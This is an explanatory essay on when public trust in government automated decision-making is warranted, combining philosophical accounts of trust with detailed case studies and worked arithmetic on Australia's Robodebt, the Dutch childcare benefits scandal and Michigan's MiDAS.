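# When public trust in government AI is warranted: lessons from automated welfare failures

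## What would make trust in a government's AI warranted?

Governments use computer systems to calculate benefits, look for fraud and reclaim money from people who seem to have been overpaid. Using a computer system to make all or part of an official decision about a person is usually called automated decision-making (ADM). Some of these systems only do arithmetic on a claimant's income. Others estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and newer ones can read documents and draft letters. In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, governments using automated systems wrongly accused large numbers of people of fraud or of owing money. People can be harmed by trusting a bad system, though they can also be too suspicious of a good one.

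A claimant with a part-time job and a small benefit might get a letter in which the welfare agency asks for $2,400 back because a computer check of old wage records found an overpayment. The claimant remembers reporting every payslip, cannot see the calculation, and has 28 days to pay or object. Paying could mean losing money they never owed, but objecting takes time and nerve and achieves nothing if the figure is right. What would be a good reason to believe the letter?

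### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Most later philosophers start from the distinction Annette Baier (1986) drew between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust*. Relying on people means counting on their behaviour, whatever their motives. Trusting them means counting on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while not expecting that they will. Baier's example is a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, and on the owner's concern for profits, after they have stopped trusting that the food is safe. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were only relying on him.

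The claimant with the letter relies on the agency in this sense because they have no other source of benefit. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) pointed out that people who mistrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, so their choices are some evidence of whether they trust it. When people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. An agency that collects most of its debts without complaint has therefore learned little about whether people believe its figures, since some will have paid out of fear.

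The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), based trust on what he called encapsulated interest, in which I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to look after my interests. A standard objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is that an employer who treats women on the staff well only because he likes to daydream about them would meet Hardin's condition without being trustworthy. The account has a more basic problem when applied to a welfare agency, because claimants cannot go elsewhere and the agency may even save money by driving them away. Any reason for the agency to handle their cases carefully has to come from another source, such as the law, professional pride or the prospect of an appeal.

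Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted, and O'Neill considers trustworthiness more important. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, which takes evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Opinion polls cannot supply that evidence, since people's attitudes may not match the facts. Direct evidence is also scarce because, as O'Neill points out, the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. An agency whose staff know that many of the debts it claims from people are wrong has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

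Baier added a moral test. She held that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken once the other knew of this reliance. Ignorance and gullibility usually weaken in this way, unlike love and professional pride. An agency that relied on claimants not checking its sums when it collected debts would fail the test, because its method would stop working once claimants understood it. Baier allowed exceptions, such as the fear of the police that helps strangers trust one another. She also worried that her test applied to only two parties at a time, when most trust depends on a wider network.

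### Trust that follows performance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) turned these ideas into a definition that is testable in principle. It starts from a "contract", which is something specific that a user expects of a system, such as correct predictions or equal treatment of different races. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can actually do would also change the trust.

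Jacovi and Miller describe a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and accurate models, so the two often go together. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, this user would trust it as much as before. Jacovi and Miller cite a medical case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Engineered trust is confidence that somebody has raised by means that would work equally well if the system did not deserve it. An official crest on a debt letter can have that effect, even if nobody at the agency intends it.

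Setting trust against desert gives four combinations, which look like this for the recipients of debt letters:

| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **The claimant trusts it** | The claimant pays a debt that is very probably real. | The claimant pays money that they may never have owed. |
| **The claimant does not trust it** | The claimant spends weeks fighting a debt that is probably correct. | The claimant objects, and has a chance of getting the error put right. |

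O'Neill calls the two mismatches misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust, and she thinks both are very common. The top left cell also includes two kinds of trust. A claimant may trust a good system because of its record or because it carries the government's crest, and Jacovi and Miller count the second kind as unwarranted even though nothing goes wrong. The distinction matters because agencies replace their software, and a claimant who trusted the old system because of the crest would trust a worse replacement just as much.

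Distrust can also be warranted, when a system's real failings cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that distrust is more than an absence of trust, since a person can be undecided. It also describes Meena Krishnamurthy's reading of Martin Luther King Jr., in which the confident belief that others will not act justly can move people to resist tyranny. Baier likewise wrote of the "virtues of watchful distrust" for people with little power. Distrust of government has a respectable history in constitutional thought, and the publisher's summary of a later book by Hardin, *Trust*, traces it to David Hume and James Madison. Distrust can also be limited to some of what an agency does. For example, a claimant may sensibly trust an agency to pay on the right day but distrust every debt it calculates from old records.

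Jacovi and Miller propose estimating how much trust in a system is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. For a public agency, the test is whether public confidence would fall if the system became less accurate, less lawful or harder to challenge. These properties can fail separately. An agency may calculate a sum correctly but have no legal power to collect it. It may also be accurate and lawful in nearly every case but give the few people it wrongs no way to challenge its decisions.

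No agency could decently run that experiment on people who depend on it for rent, but it is possible to ask how the public would learn of a decline. Does anyone outside the agency check a sample of the debts it claims? Does the agency publish the number it withdraws after objections? If a court rules against it, do people who have already paid find out? Without any such route, even high confidence cannot be following performance. Publication alone may not be enough, since O'Neill warns that a system of accountability can improve performance and still give non-experts nothing they can use to judge it. Confidence also sometimes falls for bad reasons, such as a hostile rumour, so a drop after a failure is weak evidence that confidence follows performance unless people were responding to the failure itself.

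### Who or what is the object of trust?

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. On the accounts of trust that Ryan defends, however, the trusted party must also act from good will or from a commitment for which others can hold it responsible. AI has no feelings towards anyone and cannot be held responsible, so people can only predict its behaviour from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. People are disappointed when a lift they rely on breaks down, but they do not feel betrayed by it. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets the organisations that build and use it evade responsibility.

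Jacovi and Miller argue that "reliance" misdescribes people's relationship with AI because people attribute intentions to it. That may well be true of a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner. The argument is weaker for a debt letter, where the recipient sees the agency's name and may not know what kind of software the agency used.

Ryan's own examples point to a better reply. Users of eBay rely on its website and algorithms, but they trust the company to deal with fraudsters. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who counts "firms and government bodies" among the things people can trust. Citizens can trust the institution that answers for the software, which holds the legal power to decide and can explain itself, refund money and appear in court. This reply concedes Ryan's main point about machines. It also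 means that an agency cannot shift the blame to its software, because software cannot be held responsible.

One difficulty remains in applying the definition of warranted trust to agencies instead of software. Jacovi and Miller say that it does not apply to trust between people, or to trust in a system's developer, because people can fail through bad luck. For example, someone able and willing to keep a promise may break it because they catch a cold. But luck largely averages out for an agency that decides many thousands of cases. Outsiders can measure its error rate, how often reviewers overturn its decisions, and how long it takes to pay refunds, all of which can get worse.

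The software may come from a private vendor whose name the claimant never learns. The agency then relies on the vendor, and if their contract keeps the program secret, the agency's own staff may be unable to explain a debt. Most citizens will never examine either the vendor or the agency. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) observes that the ways two people or a small community build trust are often missing at this scale. Citizens depend instead on auditors, tribunals, courts and ombudsmen. Jacovi and Miller describe how an expert's opinion can give non-experts grounds for trust "by proxy". They add that a system that cannot do what it is trusted to do must not be able to pass an evaluation. An audit that every agency passes gives the public no information. Even with these checks, the public still needs some trust, because auditors can also fail and, as O'Neill argues, no guarantee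 is ever complete.

### How an agency decides a benefit claim

A benefit decision begins with facts such as what the claimant earned, who lives in the household and how much rent they pay. An official or a program then applies rules from the legislation. Many laws also give officials discretion to weigh a person's circumstances and choose between lawful outcomes, for example by writing off a debt if repaying it would make a family lose its home. Next, the agency notifies the claimant of the result, gives reasons and explains how to object. The last stage is review. A second official may reexamine the case. A tribunal may conduct a merits review, in which it reconsiders the decision and can substitute the correct one. In judicial review, a court checks only whether the decision was lawful.

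Agencies can use automation at each of these points. Programs can collect wage records from the tax office, select claims for investigation, calculate payments, print notices, start collecting debts and sort objections. Discretion is the hardest part to automate, because fixed rules cover only the circumstances written into them, and an agency that automates the rest may stop exercising discretion altogether.

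An error at one point can pass through all the others. Suppose the claimant with the $2,400 letter earned $400 a fortnight for twelve fortnights and reported it correctly, and the law cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above $150. The benefit should fall by half of $250, or $125. But a data-matching program finds the employer in the tax records twice, under its legal name and its trading name, and adds the two entries together. Earnings of $800 give a reduction of $325. The extra $200 a fortnight adds up to a $2,400 debt that the claimant doesn't owe. An inspector who tested only whether the program applied the rule correctly would pass it, because the arithmetic is right. The payslips would settle the matter in minutes if an official looked at them and had a human override, the legal and practical power to replace the system's result.

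### Rule-based systems, learned models and language models

The program in that example is a rule-based system, meaning that people wrote its rules and the same inputs always give the same result. An expert with access to the code can trace a wrong answer to its source. But if a rule contains a mistake or is based on a misreading of the law, the program repeats the error in every case where that rule applies.

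A learned model works from patterns in past data. It might, for example, use records of earlier fraud investigations to score each new claim. Some of its scores will be wrong, and when fraud is rare, most of the people it flags can be innocent. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and the model flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about 85 per cent of those flagged have done nothing wrong. Such a score may justify looking at a file, but it is nowhere near proof. If officials used to investigate some groups more closely than others, the model will also reproduce that bias.

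Language models are learned models too, but they produce text. An agency can use one to summarise medical evidence, answer claimants' questions or draft the reasons for a decision, and newer versions can carry out several steps in a row. Given the same file twice, a model may produce different wording or a different conclusion. The reasons it writes may also have little to do with how it reached its result, even if they read well.

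These differences affect what could warrant trust. Jacovi and Miller separate intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a system reasons and finding that reasoning acceptable, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its record in use or in tests. A short set of published rules can support intrinsic trust, but only among readers who know what the rules ought to be. Most of the evidence for large learned models and language models has to be extrinsic, and it is only as good as the match between the test cases and the people the system will later affect. To produce one debt notice, a learned model may choose the claim, a rule-based program may calculate the debt and a language model may write the letter. An auditor would need separate evidence about each. The claimant sees only the letter, and its clarity and courtesy are not evidence that the wage records behind it were right.

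## What went wrong in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan?

Robodebt used only the simplest kind of software described so far, a rule-based program that Australia's welfare department used to divide people's yearly income into equal parts. The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to help choose which claims to check, but officials made the decisions that ruined families. Michigan's unemployment agency issued findings of fraud that no person had made. None of the three agencies used a language model.

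### Australia: Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Scott Morrison became Australia's minister for social services in December 2014, and within weeks he was calling himself a "welfare cop on the beat". His government wanted savings to help balance the budget. Staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, were under pressure to check more people. The department had records of about 860,000 mismatches between the income people reported to Centrelink and the income their employers reported to the tax office. In February 2015 Morrison signed a brief that proposed acting on these mismatches. The government expected the resulting package to save $1.7 billion over five years, according to the inquiry findings quoted by the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. (Sums for this case are in Australian dollars.)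 Most of the money was to come from recovering overpayments. Ministers often mentioned overpayments and fraud together, though evidence later given to the inquiry indicated that welfare fraud was tiny.

The department used income averaging to find overpayments. It divided a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the person did not explain a difference, the department demanded repayment and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. By law, benefits depended on actual income in each fortnight, so averaging could show debts that people with casual or seasonal work did not owe. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the settlement of the first class action, Murphy (2021) thought this should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible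 minister.

After a pilot that began in April 2015, the department ran the scheme in three versions. It carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under a version that began in early 2017, and 247,459 under another from October 2018, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About 81 per cent of these roughly 1.15 million reviews came after the beginning of 2017, when, as the inquiry found, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent. The Australian Greens, in *Robodebt*, put the peak at 20,000 debt notices a week in 2017. At that rate the department would have reached everyone it wrongly pursued in about five months, so the figure is either for a short peak or a count of opening letters, many of which led to no debt.

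According to both Federal Court judgments, the Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Other published totals are higher. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) gives the class action 648,000 members, but they included people whose debts were based on income details they had supplied themselves after getting a letter. Those debts did not depend on averaging, and Beach excluded them from the compensation. The Greens count 453,000 victims, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a figure of 526,000 in July 2023, according to *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*,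 a transcript published by Shorten, the minister for government services. The Greens and Albanese both attach their count to about the same $1.7 billion, so their figures do not describe a larger total debt. At the same event, Shorten spoke of the 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and "tens of thousands of others". The court's figure is the safest to use, because it is clearly defined and the judges drew it from evidence in the case.

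The scheme also lost money. As the government expanded it, the savings target rose to $4.772 billion for 2014–15 to 2021–22. The government saved an estimated $406 million and spent $971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The net cost was about $565 million. That calculation dates from 2023, and a second class action settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026, could nearly double the net cost by adding as much as $548.5 million.

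In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court, and the government's own senior lawyer advised against its position. The government then announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

In August 2022, after a change of government, Australia set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports 46 days of hearings. The Robodebt Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses, issued 180 notices demanding documents and received more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. It relied heavily on emails and briefs because direct evidence of what had happened was scarce.

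The Commission used those powers to make public many documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2021, before their release, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy. The documents supported a new legal claim that officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it, and Beach thought the case on this point was even stronger for the years from 2017. People deciding in 2021 how far to trust the department did not have this evidence.

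The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a list headed as 57 recommendations, but only 56 are numbered. The unnumbered last item is a proposal to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that exempts cabinet documents, which would have made it easier for outsiders to learn how ministers approve a scheme like Robodebt. The government called this item a "closing observation" and rejected it. It could then announce that it had accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 recommendations, although by the Commission's own count it had rejected one of 57.

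### The Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration runs an allowance that helps parents pay for childcare. Parents must supply correct information about their income and childcare. From about 2009, politicians grew more worried about fraud. The government began to justify extra checks with "business cases", in which money reclaimed from parents would help pay for the work. A later inquiry concluded that this gave officials a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

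Families were ruined mainly by the way officials, and for years the courts, applied the law. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had made any mistake could lose the entire allowance. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parent paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. About 4% of the bill would be unpaid, and the tax authority would reclaim the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would reclaim the same share of the allowance, about €417. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare agency under suspicion, knowing that this could hit law-abiding parents. It refused to let parents repay in instalments if it decided they had acted with malice or gross negligence.

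The tax authority also introduced a risk-classification model in 2013. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, and it scored new ones on how likely they were to contain errors. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Until 2018, one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the country could be entitled to the allowance, so this input made some parents more likely to be checked for a reason unrelated to anything they had done.

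The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law by keeping data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens and by using nationality in the model and in searches for organised fraud. It judged both uses of nationality discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Some of this discrimination did not involve the model, since officials also searched records by nationality themselves.

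In August 2017 the National Ombudsman described the treatment of several hundred families, but the government took this to be an isolated affair. It became clear only gradually that the problem affected the whole system. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court stopped supporting the "all or nothing" approach, and a month later an advisory committee called the tax authority's methods institutionally biased. The government at first spoke of about 26,000 affected parents. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, and the expected cost of redress had reached several billion euros. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings* records that Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the later inquiry, spoke of letters demanding €125,000 in a short time.

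The Dutch parliament investigated twice. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) after a few months' work, including hearings under oath. The committee blamed parliament for passing a rigid law with no hardship clause, the tax authority for treating mistakes as fraud, and the administrative courts for applying the law more harshly than its text required. It also complained that ministries had been slow to give it information, some of which was incomplete. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the report, but an election was already due in March, and Rutte won it and stayed on as prime minister. This weakens the contrast that Shorten (2021), then in opposition, drew later that year with Australia, where no minister had lost a post over Robodebt.

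Because the committee's remit left out blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality, its report is poor evidence that software played little part. The second inquiry, by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, had a wider brief and parliament's strongest powers, under which witnesses must appear and answer under oath. It held 40 public hearings in the autumn of 2023. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), concluded that all three branches of government had failed. It found that risk-based checks had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, in breach of their rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that agencies had disregarded safeguards that existed on paper. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

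### Michigan: MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced an old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about US$47 million. The state wanted to process claims more cheaply and catch more fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent the claimant a short questionnaire if the records differed. If the claimant did not reply in time, or chose certain answers, the agency could record a finding of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

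Michigan differed in treating a mismatch between two records as evidence of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch cannot establish, since a person can be overpaid through an honest mistake. After a fraud finding, the agency could demand the benefits back with interest, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. It stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court.

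Michigan's Auditor General, who reports to the legislature, published audits of MiDAS and of the agency's services to claimants in 2016. The best-known statistic about the system came from the agency's review of its own decisions, though people sometimes credit it to the auditors. By late 2016 the agency had re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had produced with no human involvement, and it withdrew 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent.

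The 93 per cent error rate applies only to people the agency accused of fraud, not to all unemployment claims, and it covers only part of the automated fraud findings. By the end of its review in 2017, the agency had found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Together that is about 44,000 false accusations out of some 62,800, or 70 per cent. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. But an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own errors, so the numbers are unlikely to be too high. The agency refunded about $21 million. Michigan never held a public inquiry like the Australian or Dutch ones, and much of what is known about MiDAS comes from lawsuits, audits and journalism.

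### Was automation to blame?

Many commentators blame people rather than software for Robodebt. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blamed a human "lack of judgement" about what machines could do. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, thought that the best protection against such systems is a strong culture of ethics and accountability in institutions. This view has considerable merit. The program did the arithmetic correctly, and a clerk applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debts. Officials chose the averaging rule despite legal advice that it might not fit the legislation, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention it.

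The scheme's later years are the best evidence for this view. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with the people it had written to. The extra staff did not make the debts lawful, because the department still used averaging to calculate somewhere between 52 and 66 per cent of them from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

The Royal Commission nevertheless found that the automation at the scheme's outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". One reason is that automation allowed reviews on a much larger scale. The department wanted to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it had usually made in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. If the old yearly number was about 20,000, as the weekly peak suggests, staff working at the old pace would have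 needed more than 57 years to do 1.15 million reviews. A tribunal or a journalist would probably have noticed the problem long before then, when far fewer people had been harmed.

Automation also changed how averaging was used. Before 2015, staff seldom averaged a recipient's income, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been steady. The new process dropped that check. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* treats the affair as a policy failure, but it also says that automation left recipients to disprove overpayments, with less access to case officers if they disagreed.

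Policy and automation therefore cannot be fully separated as causes. The government adopted Robodebt for its savings, and the forecast savings depended on reviews that cost very little, so ministers could not have had that policy without automation. The Commission's finding is also limited, since it called automation "a" key factor and referred to the scheme's outset. The finding fits the evidence if it means that an unlawful rule created the false debts, while automation spread them to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff who might have caught them.

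What went wrong affects which remedies are worth having. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the welfare lawyer Terry Carney argues that the new accountability rules protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm from automated decisions. If Carney is right, an agency could pass every technical test and still run a harmful scheme, because nobody had tested the policy itself.

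Automation explains less of the harm in the Dutch case. If the tax authority had chosen files by lottery, parents with small errors would still have lost everything under the "all or nothing" rule, and officials would still have pursued whole groups at once. Under a proportionate law, a high score from the same model would have led to an unfair check and perhaps a small repayment. The model partly determined who suffered, since its use of nationality put foreign parents at greater risk. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly, but the treatment would have been just as harsh.

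Michigan comes closest to a technical failure, because the false accusations came from the way the agency had programmed MiDAS to treat mismatches and missing replies as fraud. Accusations made without staff were wrong 85 per cent of the time, and those involving staff were still wrong 44 per cent of the time. The gap suggests that staff prevented some errors, but the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received the easier or more obviously fraudulent ones. The state had also set heavy penalties and decided that silence could count against a claimant, and those choices would have harmed people under any computer system.

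## How did claimants come to carry the burden of proof?

In a civil court, a plumber who sues a customer over an unpaid bill has the burden of proof, which means the plumber must produce evidence for the claim and loses if the evidence falls short. The customer does not have to prove that the plumber never came. A welfare agency that tells someone to repay a benefit makes the same kind of claim. Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services accepted this, at least on paper. Its staff guideline said that "evidence is required to support the claim" that a recoverable debt exists, as Carney noted in *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018).

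In those years the department found about 300,000 mismatches annually between the income people reported and their employers' tax records. It treated a mismatch as a reason to make enquiries. Staff chose about 7 per cent of the cases, read each file and contacted the person. If they still could not explain the difference, they used their legal powers to make the employer provide more detailed pay records. The department left most other mismatches alone because chasing them would have cost more than it was likely to recover.

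### From a mismatch to a debt

Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax office's income figures as its main source and could raise a debt without confirming them with the employer or the recipient. The Royal Commission's overview, republished in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls this the major difference from the old process.

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December. For the next 13 fortnights the worker earns nothing, truthfully reports this to Centrelink, and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the first $100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't affect the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The worker earned nothing while on the benefit, so the true debt is zero.

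The process started with a comparison of records. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from a court case about one of these debts, describes the method used from February 2017. The department multiplied a person's income for the year by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, then compared the result with the income they had reported. The warehouse worker earned $26,000 and spent half the year on benefit, so the department would expect $13,000 in reported income but find none. Both records are accurate, and the mismatch comes from the department's assumption that the worker earned money evenly through the year.

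Claimants then received a letter, sometimes five years after the events. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", although the department had not invoked any legal power to demand an answer. The staff who set up the original online system left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

The online form showed the employer's name and the total earnings. Some people confirmed these details because they were correct for the year, but the form contained no warning that the department would then spread the total across their fortnights. The warehouse worker could therefore answer truthfully and end up with a false debt.

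A worker who spotted the problem had to show what they had really earned in each fortnight, usually with old payslips or bank statements. The Commission heard that Centrelink refused to review debts without such documents, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If the worker could not find them, or never answered, the department used the average:

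| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not applicable | $150 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged debt comes to $5,850. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee", when people had not provided the information it wanted. The penalty would bring the demand to $6,435.

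The result depends on the dates the employer gave the tax office. If the employer had entered July to December, the department would have averaged the $26,000 over those months only and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more exact than the financial year, and a casual worker can remain employed for months without working a shift.

Averaging could also understate a real debt. If the worker had earned the $26,000 while on benefit and hidden it, the true debt would be the full $600 for each of 13 fortnights, or $7,800. The department would have had the same two records, a yearly total of $26,000 and reported earnings of zero, and would again have demanded $5,850. The demand is the same in both cases because averaging ignores when the money was earned, and the benefit depends on that timing.

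The department had evidence of this problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with amounts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Some of the differences may have been small, but others could be very large. In five cases that Carney quotes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report on the scheme, recalculation reduced the total debt from about $16,200 to about $1,200 and eliminated two of the five debts. The Ombudsman chose these cases as illustrations, so they are not a guide to the average error.

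### What silence proves

In pilots during 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. The Commission thought officials could have expected from this that the automated system would raise averaged debts against most of the people it targeted. Defenders of the scheme, however, often described averaging as a last resort.

Raising a debt because someone has not replied makes sense only if people who don't reply are more likely to owe money than people who do. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 mismatches are real debts and 700 are not, and that 40 per cent of the people in each group fail to reply. Then 120 people who owe money and 280 who do not will fail to reply. If the department raises debts against all 400, 70 per cent of those debts will be false, the same proportion as among all 1,000 mismatches. In this case, failing to reply is no evidence that someone owes money.

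Silence would be some evidence of a debt if people with real debts stayed silent more often than people without them. This is plausible, since people who know the department is wrong have a reason to object, while those who know it is right may prefer to avoid contact. But with 300 real debts in 1,000, a silent person is more likely than not to owe money only if real debtors are more than two and a third times as likely as everyone else to stay silent. If 30 per cent of the people without debts failed to reply, for example, more than 70 per cent of those with debts would have to do the same.

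A response rate as low as the pilots' makes even this impossible. If 600 of the 1,000 people don't respond and only 300 of the 1,000 owe money, at least half of those who don't respond owe nothing, even if they include every real debtor. The 300 is an assumption, and the results would be less bad if more of the mismatches were real debts. The department had little basis for assuming that more were, because it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots.

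People also had many innocent reasons not to reply. Some had moved house, some had stopped receiving benefits years earlier and no longer checked their government inbox, and others were too ill or distressed to deal with the letter.

Deanna Amato never received the department's letters. She had worked for a Melbourne café business while studying full-time in 2012, and had reported her income to Centrelink for each fortnight in which she received a student benefit. In September 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left three years earlier. She was no longer on benefits and had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. The post office returned the second letter, but the department kept writing to the same address.

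On 27 and 28 February 2018 an official rang Amato's mobile phone and left messages asking her to call back. Within an hour of the second call, an official had averaged her income, dividing her yearly total of $24,811 by 366 days and multiplying the result by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. On that basis the department claimed $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10 for not providing information. It took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87 that September, and she learned of the debt from her accountant the following January.

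When Amato rang to ask about it, an official noticed that the department had charged her for a fortnight in which it had not paid her. The official removed that fortnight but kept the average for the others. She sued in June 2019. In July the department finally used its powers to ask her employer and her bank for records, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others.

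### Carney's decisions and the Amato case

Carney had been a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which conducted merits reviews of Centrelink's decisions. In his first Robodebt ruling, in March 2017, he found automated averaging unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method. Carney's 2018 article sets out the legal argument in full.

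Under Australian social security law, a person owes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the legislation creates it. For benefits of this kind, that required the person to have received more than they were entitled to, given their actual income in each fortnight. Officials therefore had to be satisfied about the person's fortnightly income before they could claim a debt.

In *McDonald*, a 1984 case about a pension, the Full Federal Court held that neither side has a formal burden of proof before Centrelink or the tribunal. Officials must look at all the evidence, and if they remain unsure, the result depends on what they are deciding. If they want to cancel a pension but cannot establish that the person's circumstances have changed, they must leave it in place. If they are deciding whether someone should have received a pension in the first place, and cannot establish that the person was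 ever eligible, they have no basis for granting it. For debts, Carney argued, the starting position is that no debt exists, so Centrelink has a "practical" burden because its claim fails if the evidence is inadequate. In LSJ's *Bringing robo debts before the law*, Carney wrote more bluntly that Centrelink bears the onus of proof, but his longer explanation is closer to what the court held.

Carney added that a claim of debt needs fairly strong evidence. Under a principle from the 1938 High Court case *Briginshaw*, a more serious allegation calls for better proof, and officials should not rely on "inexact proofs" or "indirect inferences". An alleged debt carries a stigma, and some professions require applicants to disclose one. The principle helps Carney's case but is not essential to it, because an average with no evidence of steady earnings would fail even the ordinary test of whether the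 debt was more likely than not.

The department could not rely on the claimant's agreement either. Carney cited legal authority that officials must make their own findings even when a claimant concedes a point, so a click to confirm a yearly total could not establish a fortnightly debt. But he did not think the tribunal should usually declare such people free of debt, because some of them might have been overpaid. He preferred that the tribunal cancel the averaged debt and send the case back to Centrelink, with a direction to use actual earnings for each fortnight.

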